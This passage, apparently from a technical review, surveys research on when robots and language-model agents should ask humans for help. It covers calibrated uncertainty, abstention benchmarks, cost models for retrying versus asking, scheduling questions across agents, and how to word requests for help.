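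The planner also needs a correct description of the scene. If the camera software misses the plastic bowl, the planner may be highly confident about the metal one. The robot must then be able to carry out the chosen action. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The person must also answer correctly, because the robot treats the reply as correct.

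Because of these assumptions, KnowNo can't replace an impasse detector. The Minecraft planner that lacks the pickaxe rule may have a confidence of 0.95 in "mine stone". The prediction set then contains only that option, so the agent tries it without asking. When it fails, the calculation doesn't take the failure into account, and the planner may be just as confident the next time. Calibrating on similar Minecraft scenes would lower the confidence an option needs to enter the set, but the agent would then ask more questions everywhere, including where it didn't need to. The agent in the desert might not ask either, because "gather wood" may well be the right next step for its task.

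A failure counter flags both agents, but late. That delay is acceptable when the agent is dealing with a block of stone, but not a microwave. An agent therefore needs a check before actions with serious consequences, as well as a way to detect when it was confidently wrong. Some information gaps become visible only midway through a task, so a single check at the start isn't enough.

### Does the robot ask about the right things?

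A robot that asks about everything will meet almost any success target, so a high success rate doesn't show that it can tell a vague instruction from a clear one. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests that ability directly with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it "into a ceramic mug" in the first version and "into a mug" in the second, with both a ceramic and a glass mug available. It should ask only in the second version.

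KnowNo and two related conformal methods did poorly on AmbiK with all four language models tested. In most tests, the robot either always asked for help or never did, whether or not the instruction was vague. A simpler method, which had the model label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain", matched the user's intention more often than these three did in most cases. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on its original tasks, they got results similar to the published ones, so they attribute the difference to AmbiK's harder tasks, which have longer plans and more objects. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all very old by now, and current planners may do better.

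AmbiK also distinguishes between kinds of vagueness. The robot should ask which mug the user prefers, because only the user knows, but it should work out for itself that bread goes in the toaster. Ivanova and colleagues think a robot should usually be able to choose a microwave-safe plate without asking too, although they tolerate unnecessary questions more when safety is involved. By this standard, a good planner wouldn't need to ask about the metal bowl, because it would give the plastic one a confidence close to 1, but it would have to ask if there were two plastic bowls.

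### Methods that need no token probabilities

KnowNo needs the probabilities of the answer letters, and many of the best current models don't provide them. The easiest substitute is to have the model state its confidence. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), for example, includes a prompt that instructs a robot planner to reply with only a percentage.

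Stated confidence can be a poor substitute. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of KnowNo that used these scores in a task where a robot has to find the objects an instruction refers to. Asking about the objects it selected uncovered hardly more of the right ones than asking about objects chosen at random. The model often gave zero confidence to objects it had wrongly dismissed. When too few objects scored above zero, the software filled the rest of the set at random, which accidentally helped.

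Zhang and colleagues instead estimate confidence from the model's record on similar cases. For a new request, their software estimates how often the model was right on a collection of labelled images and instructions, giving more weight to examples with similar images and wording. If the model picked out the right object in 12 of 20 closely similar examples, then ignoring the weighting, the estimate is about 60%, regardless of the model's stated confidence. When there are few similar examples, the estimate is uncertain, which is a sign that the object or request is unfamiliar.

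They tested the method on a real robot with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". A person confirmed or rejected objects when the robot asked. Over 70 trials per method, the three versions that used the new estimates chose the wrong object 2, 8 and 9 times. GPT-5.1 did so 26 times when it decided alone and 28 times when it used the same camera software as the new method. Better object detection therefore made no difference, and the main problem was that GPT-5.1 committed to an object too early. The method needs labelled examples, but in a separate test about 1,000 images were enough to be useful.

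### When none of the options will work

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their controller proposes ten possible movements. One model predicts what the camera would show after each, and another describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, then scores these descriptions along with "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns the scores into a prediction set, which determines what the robot does:

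| Prediction set | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks what the person wants |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over and correct the movement |

Most of the corrections happen through a hand-held control device, and the robot's controller learns from them.

Yuan and colleagues obtain the scores indirectly from the model's own statements. The model first lists what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, then scores the options separately for each meaning. One of their instructions is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole, a model asked directly tends to approve them. If it first estimates a 30% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a score of about 0.3, because none of the movements would suit a left-handed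 person.

Asking for clarification raised the success rate on vague instructions by 15% compared with an uncalibrated version, although each task had only 20 such trials. In a cup-moving task, people had to help during 6% of the steps, with each question counted as one step, compared with 10% of the steps when they watched the robot and intervened whenever they saw fit.

This covers part of the gap between asking beforehand and detecting an impasse, but it relies on the robot accurately predicting what each movement will do. A robot that wrongly predicts progress, like the stalled planners in *Stuck in Place*, would put the failing movement in its prediction set and repeat it.

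### When the camera hasn't seen enough

Sometimes an instruction is clear but the robot lacks the evidence to answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an elderly person who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot hasn't been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry, and the person could slip. Declining to answer is called **abstention**, and an agent has to recognise that it should abstain before it can ask a useful question or go and look.

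Missing information is common. Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of indoor spaces and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot. About 32% of the questions lacked information needed for an answer. The researchers then built a test of 1,636 unanswerable questions of five kinds. The table shows how often the best model and people correctly abstained.

| Why the robot can't answer | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
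|---|---|---|---|
| It would have to move something | What is inside the closed box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several? | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The recording doesn't show it | Who put the vase there? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of, when there isn't one? | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| It is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
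| All | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

The model did worst when several objects fitted the description, as with the two bowls, which matches what Yeke and colleagues found for instructions.

Telling a model that it may abstain makes it abstain more, but often on questions it could answer. With such a prompt, one small model caught 76% of unanswerable questions instead of 29%, while the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 57%. Further training raised the catch rate to 83%, but Wu and colleagues got the same figure when they trained the model with random images. It had learned that questions with certain words, such as "who", tend to be unanswerable. Such word cues don't help with the bathroom floor, because the same question becomes answerable once the robot has been inside.

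*Semantic Flip* (2026) tries to remove this shortcut by changing one half of each training example. It either keeps the video and rewrites the question so that it can't be answered from the video, or keeps the question and erases the relevant object from the video. These pairs are used to train a small classifier attached to an unchanged vision-language model. On part of Wu and colleagues' test, the classifier caught 82% of the unanswerable questions but also refused 48% of the answerable ones. The best prompted model, more than four times as large, caught 89% and refused 76%. The classifier is better overall, but it still refuses so many answerable questions that a household robot using it would be frustrating to live with.

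The same approach can stop a robot before it sets off for a place it has no reason to choose. On a navigation test, the approach achieved a high F1 score of 0.96. But half of the unanswerable requests in that test were about things no ordinary camera can measure, such as the temperature of a laboratory, so their wording may have made them easier to spot.

More reasoning does not reliably help models notice missing information. In *Semantic Flip*'s tests, having a large model think step by step cut the share of unanswerable questions it caught from 95% to 20%, apparently because it reasoned its way to plausible answers. In Yuan and colleagues' robot tests, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning often led to a question in nearly every trial. Models also struggle when the evidence is poor rather than missing. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), they abstain when an image or text is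 absent but try to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), which includes views with hidden objects, no model exceeded 55% on both the share of unanswerable cases it caught and the share of its abstentions that were correct.

A robot can sometimes get the missing evidence itself. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), it gathers new views of the scene and bases its clarifying question on what it finds. It could go and look at the bathroom floor, for example. But looking around doesn't help if the request is unclear. When Wu and colleagues gave a navigating agent vague questions, such as one that didn't specify which pillow, it processed 51 camera frames on average instead of 36, and its success rate fell from 77% to 61%.

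### From clarification to movement

*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between a robot's question and its action. The system asks about a vague request, such as tidying a desk, then generates a picture of the finished scene for the user to approve. Six participants rated how well the picture matched their intention at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for a model that asked nothing. The study is tiny and involves no robot, but a picture can expose a misunderstanding before a robot moves anything.

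*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects the conversation directly to a robot arm. In one task, the person asks for water to be poured from "the cup" when there is a red cup, a green cup and a white cup. If an instruction is ambiguous, the planner produces a special marker that stops the arm and triggers a question. Once the answers make clear what the person wants, the planner writes out the full instruction and checks whether the object is present. It then produces a marker that either starts the controller or refuses the task.

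Training one system to do both was difficult. The planner first learned from 1,150 artificial dialogues, and the controller then learned from 410 human demonstrations. When the researchers also adjusted the planner during the second stage, it completely lost its ability to hold the dialogue, so they had to freeze it and train only the controller and a small component that connects the two.

Lin and colleagues' integrated system succeeded in 82.7% of 220 trials across 11 tasks when given ambiguous instructions. π0, a strong robot control model, succeeded in 79.1% when given clear instructions from the start. On the ambiguous instructions, π0 combined with a separate planner 36 times as large as Lin and colleagues' succeeded in 78.2%. The integrated system's lead over this combination is about ten trials and could be luck, so its main advantage is its smaller size.

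The questions in these tasks were also fairly easy. They only had to establish which fruit, cup or block the person meant, and the training dialogues covered the same kinds of task. Unlike KnowNo, the system has no threshold ε to adjust, so a user who wants it to be more careful around a microwave would have to retrain the planner.

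## Deciding whether to ask or keep trying

An agent that has failed twice at a sub-task can try a third time or send a question. The choice depends on those failures, how likely each option is to work, and how much time, effort and money each would take.

### Comparing one more attempt with a question

Suppose another attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, while a question costs A. The cost A includes the expert's time, the disruption to whatever they were doing, and the agent's wait for a reply. Assume for now that the answer always solves the problem. An agent that asks immediately pays A. An agent that tries once more, and asks only if that fails, pays c for certain and A with probability 1 − q, which averages c + (1 − q)A. The extra attempt is therefore worthwhile when

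c < qA.

If an attempt takes 10 units of effort and has a 30% chance of avoiding a question that takes 60, the agent should try, because the attempt saves 18 units on average, which is more than the 10 it takes.

If q stayed at 30% forever, the agent would never ask. But repeated failure is evidence that the approach can't work, and this lowers q. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for an agent that searches its records for a fact that may not be there. Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

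q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The denominator is the probability of k failures in a row, either because the fact isn't there or because every search missed it. The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, that k searches miss it, and that the next one finds it.

The formula also fits repeated attempts at a sub-task, if p is the probability that the agent's approach can work at all. Here are the values for p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, with an attempt costing 10 and a question costing 60.

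| Failures so far | Chance that the approach can work | q | qA | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 18.0 | Try |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 12.9 | Try |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 8.2 | Ask |

The agent should try twice, then ask if both attempts fail. This costs 50 on average, compared with 60 for asking immediately, 52 for asking after one failure and 51 for asking after three. An agent that slightly misjudges p or α, and so asks one attempt too early or too late, adds only 1 or 2 to the average cost. The agent needs to look only one attempt ahead because q can only fall, so once an attempt isn't worth its cost, no later attempt will be.

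If an agent asks when its consecutive failures exceed n_max, asking after the second failure means setting n_max = 1. The example is only an illustration. It uses invented costs and doesn't treat delay separately. With the same p and α, n_max = 3 would be best if a question cost about 13 to 23 times as much as an attempt.

Two of the simplifications are easy to relax. If an answer works only with probability h and the agent can ask again, getting one that works costs A/h on average. With h = 0.5, the question in the example effectively costs 120, and the agent should make a third attempt before asking. The cost of an attempt, c, must also include the expected damage. If trying to heat a bowl carries a 1% risk of a fire costing 10,000, this adds 100 to c. The attempt then costs more than the question, so the robot should ask first even if the attempt is nearly certain to succeed.

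### The failure threshold in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for their Minecraft agent, n_max, by varying it on two tasks, crafting a wooden sword and crafting a stone pickaxe. Whenever the agent asked for help, an interpreter model questioned the expert. The agent crafted the sword every time with n_max as high as 5, but its success rate on the pickaxe dropped sharply once n_max went above 3.

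Raising n_max from 1 to 3 on the pickaxe task also cut human participation, measured as the expert's share of the total time, from nearly 30% to 10%. Some of this drop may come from longer runs, since an agent that waits longer before asking takes longer overall. The expert's time also fell in absolute terms, but it levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds.

Wang and colleagues interpret this plateau as the time a person needs to diagnose and correct a gap that the agent can't fill by itself. That makes sense, because an agent that lacks the pickaxe rule has to ask at least once, no matter how long it keeps trying. Raising n_max above 3 could therefore save little more human time while greatly reducing success.

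Wang and colleagues explain that asking late can reduce success, even if the agent eventually gets its answer, because more unaided attempts give it more chances to reach a state from which it can't recover. A time limit on the whole task could have a similar effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Total time also became much more variable at high thresholds, because some runs got lucky and others fell into long loops.

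A higher threshold probably works for the sword because the agent's failures on that task are more often temporary. Without any help, the agent completed 64% of the medium-difficulty tasks, which include the sword, but only 10% of the hard ones, which include the pickaxe. The sword also takes fewer steps, so the agent has fewer places to get stuck.

How many attempts the agent should make before asking depends heavily on p. In the worked example, it should make five if p is 0.9 instead of 0.6, and none if p is 0.2.

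This makes it doubtful that one threshold suits all tasks. Even the pickaxe task includes both chopping wood, where a second attempt often works, and mining stone, where every attempt fails without the right tool. A threshold of 3 is a compromise between the two. An agent that keeps a tally, as Lee and colleagues' agent does, could use it to estimate p for each sub-task and set the threshold accordingly.

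### Updating the estimate during an attempt

A failure counter updates only when an attempt ends. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes Bayesian self-escalation, a rule that updates the estimated chance of success during an attempt. In the paper, a small language model starts writing an answer and can hand the task to a stronger model at any point. The helper is another model, but the decision has the same structure as deciding whether to ask a person.

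Each token the small model writes gives some signal of whether the answer will succeed, such as how uncertain the model was when choosing that token. The method learns from earlier answers marked right or wrong how much more common each signal is in successes than in failures. It then multiplies the current odds of success by that ratio. For example, a 60% chance of success means odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal twice as common in failures halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance.

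The counting formula uses the same arithmetic. With α = 0.5, a hopeless approach is twice as likely to fail on a given attempt as one that can work, so one failure lowered the chance in the table from 0.60 to 0.43.

To decide whether to hand over, let B be the current estimate that the agent will succeed alone, h the chance that the helper will succeed, L the loss from a wrong result, and R the cost of finishing alone. Handing over costs A + (1 − h)L on average, and finishing alone costs R + (1 − B)L. The agent should hand over if

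B < h − (A − R)/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, h is 0.9, A is 0.15 and L is 1. With these values, an agent with almost no work left should hand over if its estimate is below 0.75.

This comparison ignores the option to continue for a while and decide later. In the simulation, an agent using it handed over 68% of the tasks, mostly at the first token, because the starting estimate of 60% was already below the threshold. Taking future evidence into account reduced handovers to 40% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%, while using less compute. An agent should therefore wait longer when waiting takes little time or compute and provides useful evidence. The Minecraft agent on the grass has less reason to wait, because every extra search takes time and reveals little.

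Shaikh also ran a simpler version, with a fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. Handing 37% of tasks to the larger model partway through raised the success rate to 74.7%. This used about as many tokens in total as the small model alone, because abandoning failing answers early saved roughly as many tokens as the larger model used. When the small model had to finish every answer before the decision to hand over, reaching 75.0% took 41% more tokens than running the small model alone.

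The test covers one pair of models, both small by current standards. It also shows a limit on what a stronger model can add, since the larger model failed 43 of the 97 tasks the smaller one had failed. A person who knows where the mugs are is less likely to have the same gaps in knowledge as the robot, but their time costs much more than extra tokens.

The rule works only if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that tasks with an estimate of 70% succeed about 70% of the time. To test this, Shaikh made some failures in the simulation produce the same signals as successes. Disguising 30% of failures this way lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over fewer tasks (37%, down from 47%), even though it needed more help.

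The overconfident Minecraft planner has the same problem, but an embodied agent can at least lower its estimate each time it fails to break the stone.

### Predicting whether help will work

In practice, the chance that help works, h, varies with the situation and the person, although so far it has been a fixed number. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped. They used reinforcement learning on data from 134 simulated exploration runs.

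They then tested the result on a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised it in ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. When the robot sent an alert, the supervisor could place a point on the map for it to walk to. The comparison was a fixed rule that sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

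| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned rule, the robot sent fewer alerts and explored more. Both kinds of alert also meant less work for people than no alerts, because they no longer had to watch the robot constantly. A robot that asks questions can save human attention overall if the alternative is continuous supervision.

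The robot did not use a language model as its planner, and the fixed rule's limits were only 10 and 12 seconds, so longer limits might have led to fewer unnecessary alerts. Separate simulations suggest that predicting the benefit of help is useful. In them, the robot explored more area with the learned rule than with the fixed rule, and it achieved more than half of that gain with a simple rule of asking when predicted solo progress was low and the predicted benefit of help was high. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 moments in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so at least some of the progress after an intervention was due to the person.

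### What an interruption costs

The burden of a question, A, is hard to measure. Laboratory studies often measure how long people take to resume a task after an interruption. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, this delay ranged from 485 to 639 milliseconds, depending on when the interruption came. If this delay were the whole burden, agents could ask questions almost without limit.

But interruptions can strain people even when they don't slow them down. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The 50 to 60 seconds in the Minecraft experiment likewise include reading and answering, but not the strain on someone who is busy with something else. The experts in that experiment had agreed to sit and wait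 for questions.

There is also evidence for holding a question that isn't urgent until the person reaches a natural break. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional programmers whose software offered them a total of 229 unprompted suggestions. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a break, such as just after saving a finished change, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. This evidence is indirect, because the study covered suggestions rather than questions from a stuck agent.

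An agent that considers only its own task may do the reverse. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a university hospital. Staff must load each robot and receive its delivery. Under a rule designed to minimise late deliveries, 46% of robot missions began when none of the hospital's transport workers was free, compared with 18% when the software assigned about the same number of missions at random. Presumably robots seem most useful when staff are busy, which is also when staff have no time to help them.

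Allowing a robot mission only when free staff could support it halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness further. Most of that improvement came from using the robots less. Human transport without robots still had the lowest average lateness, so in this model the robots' need for help outweighed their benefit.

A question is also more of a burden if it seems unnecessary. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, count each question as one unit of attention, then add up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one if it is not worth asking. A language model decides how much to add. To check its scores, two people compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher total more tiring 75% of the time. The scores for whether questions were worth asking predicted these judgments nearly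 as well alone (73.6%), while the questions' length in words did little better than chance (56.7%).

The researchers then limited how many questions eight language models could ask simulated users in customer-service tasks. Without a limit, the models scored 49.4 out of 100 on average.

| Maximum questions | Attention cost saved | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
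| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Limiting the models to one question lost a large share of the points that questions added. The loss looks small because the models could do much of the work without asking. Instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%.

Setting the same limit on questions for every model has the same weakness as using a single n_max. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points by asking 1.6 questions on average, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points by asking 5.7. Under one plausible penalty for using the human's attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

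Having a model check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, with little loss of reward. Without that record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

### Carrying on while the question waits

An agent can keep working after it asks a human for help. For example, a robot can ask "Where are the clean mugs?" and keep opening cupboards. If it finds them, it can withdraw the question before the person spends time answering.

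Wang, Liu and Wang include this option in their model. Time passes in periods, and the person is available in each with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. Each period of delay costs w and each answer costs η. An agent with a pending question and no other work should keep searching while the person is away if

q(η + w/a) > c.

This is the earlier comparison with A replaced by the cost of the answer plus the expected wait. It omits the cost of sending the question because the agent has already incurred it.

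When to ask and when to stop searching are therefore separate decisions. In an example with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5 again, w and η equal 1, the search cost is 0.1, and the person is available half the time. While it waits for an answer, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. It should ask immediately if the cost of notifying the person is 1.5, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

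Having other work to do can be a reason to ask earlier. Suppose one search settles whether the answer is in the records, and the chance that it is there is 50%. Notifying the person costs 1, and the other costs are as before. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one period of other work left should ask immediately. If the person is available, it does that work while they answer and loses no time; otherwise, it searches. Asking immediately raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

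In this example, the extra work changes the agent's first move only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. But when Wang, Liu and Wang allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. A robot that can lay the table while it waits should usually ask about drinks before it starts laying it.

The benefit depends heavily on the cost of the person's attention. In the same example, an agent that couldn't search after asking would search first, and the person would answer half the time. Being able to search after asking reduces the total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55, and the person answers 75% of the time. If notifying the person cost 10% more, the saving would disappear.

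### One person serving several agents

One person often has to answer requests from many machines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond when a car requests information rather than watching it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. When two requests reach the same assistant at once, answering one delays the other.

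Scoring each question on its own task, such as by the task's urgency, and answering the highest score first is not always optimal, however the score is calculated. Wang, Liu and Wang prove this with a counterexample in which three agents have no other work and one person is always available but answers only one question per period. Each agent needs only one search to find out whether its records contain the answer.

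| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 75% |
| Y | 1 | 10% |
| Z | 0.5 | 0% |

With only X and Y, the person should answer X first, for a total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If Z is added, the person should answer Y first, for a total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, even though X and Y haven't changed. Answering X first would probably leave both Y and Z waiting. If the person answers Y while X searches, X will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for Z.

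Finding the best plan for a large group takes too much computation, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang's alternative, the **Pairwise Coordination Policy**, needs exact solutions only for single tasks and pairs. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i with a person to itself, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The cost of sharing is

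Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j.

The policy estimates the whole group's future cost by adding all the single-task and sharing costs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. The plan specifies which agents search or work, which question to send, and which question the person answers.

For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, their delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the agent with the higher penalty first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2.

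On 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, the policy came very close to the best possible result.

| Method | Average cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% |
| Same method without sharing costs | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from comparing the costs of searching and asking for each task. Adding the sharing costs makes little difference in groups this small, but it matters more as groups grow. In a separate set of simulations, the average saving rose from 2.3% for four tasks to 12.1% for 48.

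Wang, Liu and Wang also tested the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. Each group had four agents and a scripted human who always answered correctly. The agents made no mistakes, so the methods differed only in coordination. When the human was available in a quarter of the periods and searching was expensive, including the sharing costs saved 11.2% on average. The agents searched more and asked 3.0 questions per group instead of 4.0. But the saving varied widely across the ten groups, and in the other three settings it was between 0% and 2.5%.

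The policy needs estimates of p, α and a, which a real system would have to learn. When the researchers set the person's availability 0.2 too low, the version without sharing costs did slightly better. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. But a robot choosing between two bowls can guess, and a wrong guess may have serious consequences.

The assumption about availability is also unrealistic. In the model, the person answers at most one question per period, and their availability in one period doesn't predict their availability in the next. People often answer several questions in one sitting and then leave. Wang, Liu and Wang point out that agents should then have their questions ready when the person arrives, which may mean asking before they have finished searching.

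## Writing a question the expert can answer

The expert has usually been doing something else and hasn't watched the agent fail, so the request must let them understand the situation, find the cause of the problem, and give an answer the agent can carry out. "I can't find stone" is a poor request because it leaves out what the agent is carrying, where it has looked, and what information it needs.

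### What people need to know about a failure

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which facts help untrained people diagnose a robot's failure. A simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons: the object was too far away, too close to other objects, hidden or missing, or the robot was lost or had a motor control fault. Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation. The table shows how each kind was worded when the object was hidden.

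| Condition | Failed action | Last successful action | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | | | |
| Action | "Robot could not find the object" | | |
| Context | "Robot could not find the object" | | "because the object is hidden from view" |
| Action with history | "could not find the desired object" | "finished scanning objects at its current location" | |
| Context with history | "could not find the desired object" | "finished scanning objects at its current location" | "because the desired object is hidden from view" |

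Das and colleagues recruited 80 people, who first watched three successful runs. In the first stage, participants tried to identify the cause and solution of six failures without explanations. In the second, they did the same for twelve more failures, with the explanations assigned to their condition. The researchers excluded ten people who made no mistakes in the first stage, which left 70, or 13 to 15 per condition, and measured how much each person's F1 score rose between the two stages.

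The next table groups the conditions by whether they included context or history. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Finding the cause | Finding the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Context against no explanation | Better (p = 0.001) | Better (p = 0.007) |
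| Context against action only | Better (p = 0.014) | No significant difference reported |
| History against no explanation | Better (p = 0.003) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| Overall effect of context | Significant (p = 0.002) | Short of significance |
| Overall effect of history | Significant (p = 0.04) | Not significant (p = 0.25) |

Context made the clearest difference. The evidence for mentioning the last successful action is weaker, because Das and colleagues reported no significant advantage over explanations that omitted it. Some of the apparent benefit of mentioning it may come from giving any explanation at all.

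Explanations were especially useful for faults that people couldn't see, such as a robot that had lost track of its position. Compared with no explanation, context with history helped people identify both the causes of these faults (p = 0.002) and the solutions (p = 0.044), although the overall effect on solutions fell just short of significance. For visible faults, context with history helped people find the cause, but no kind of explanation significantly improved their solutions, though action with history came closest (p = 0.073).

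*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) gives firmer evidence about solutions. In this earlier experiment with 45 people, participants chose significantly better remedies when they were given context than when they were told only which action had failed.

In a follow-up to the 2021 study, a small neural network wrote the context-with-history explanations from data such as the robot's distance from the object and the status of each action. After training on kitchen scenes, it produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average in an unfamiliar office. In a test with 41 people, explanations from the best version helped participants find causes (p < 0.001). Their effect on finding solutions was not quite significant (p = 0.060), while the effect of hand-written explanations was (p = 0.038). The two kinds did not differ significantly, but groups of 12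 to 15 people are too small to show that they are equally good.

The context in these explanations nearly gave away the answer. "Because the object is hidden from view" states the cause, so it's unsurprising that readers could identify it. A stuck agent often doesn't know the cause, so it can only report observations that an expert might use to work it out.

### When the agent knows what it needs

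Sometimes the agent knows what would solve the problem and only has to describe it clearly. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied robots assembling IKEA furniture. Before and after every step, the robots' software checks conditions such as whether the robot is holding the table leg. If a condition fails, the software looks up something a person could do to fix it, such as handing over a particular leg. It then searches for the best sentence to request that action.

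The simplest way to choose a sentence is to score how well it fits the desired action. This favours short, ambiguous requests. "Give me the white leg" fits perfectly well even if there are two white legs. Tellex and colleagues therefore score each sentence s by the probability that a listener would choose the right action, a*. In simplified form,

score(s) = fit(s, a*) / Σ fit(s, a),

where the sum covers every action the listener might think the robot wants. The fit comes from a model of language that they trained on requests people had written for one another.

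Suppose "the white leg" has a fit of 0.9 with each of two legs. Its score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5. If "the white leg that is on the black table" has a fit of 0.8 with the right leg and 0.1 with the other, its score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. The longer request scores higher, even though it fits the right leg slightly less well, because it mostly rules out the wrong one.

In the online test from *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, people read a request, looked at a picture of the scene and chose which of five videos showed the action the robot needed.

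| Request | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | "Help me" | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit to the action | "Give me the white leg" | 52% |
| Listener model | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | | 94% |

"Help me" did no better than chance (20%). Requests written with the listener model did significantly better, but still far worse than the researchers' own wording. The model's sentences came from a tiny grammar, and many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it. A modern language model has a much larger vocabulary, but it can make the same mistake if it doesn't check what else in the room fits its description.

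Tellex and colleagues then had 16 people help real robots while working on a furniture task of their own. Half heard "Please help me" and half heard requests from the listener model. The specific requests raised the share of error-free interventions from 57% to 78% (p = 0.039). Excluding requests to hand something over, help took 25 seconds with the specific requests instead of 33, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.092). The rise in eventual success from 70% to 80% wasn't significant either, probably because people could try several things within the 60-second limit. The live test did not include template requests.

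People had trouble with the requested action as well as the wording. About half the requests asked them to hand a part to the robot, which they found hard even after practice. Tellex and colleagues suggest asking them to put the part on the floor near the robot instead. A request should also let the helper choose when the choice doesn't matter. Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, in *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner*, give the example of asking for any unattached white leg, which saves the helper from looking for a particular one.

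### When the agent doesn't know why it failed

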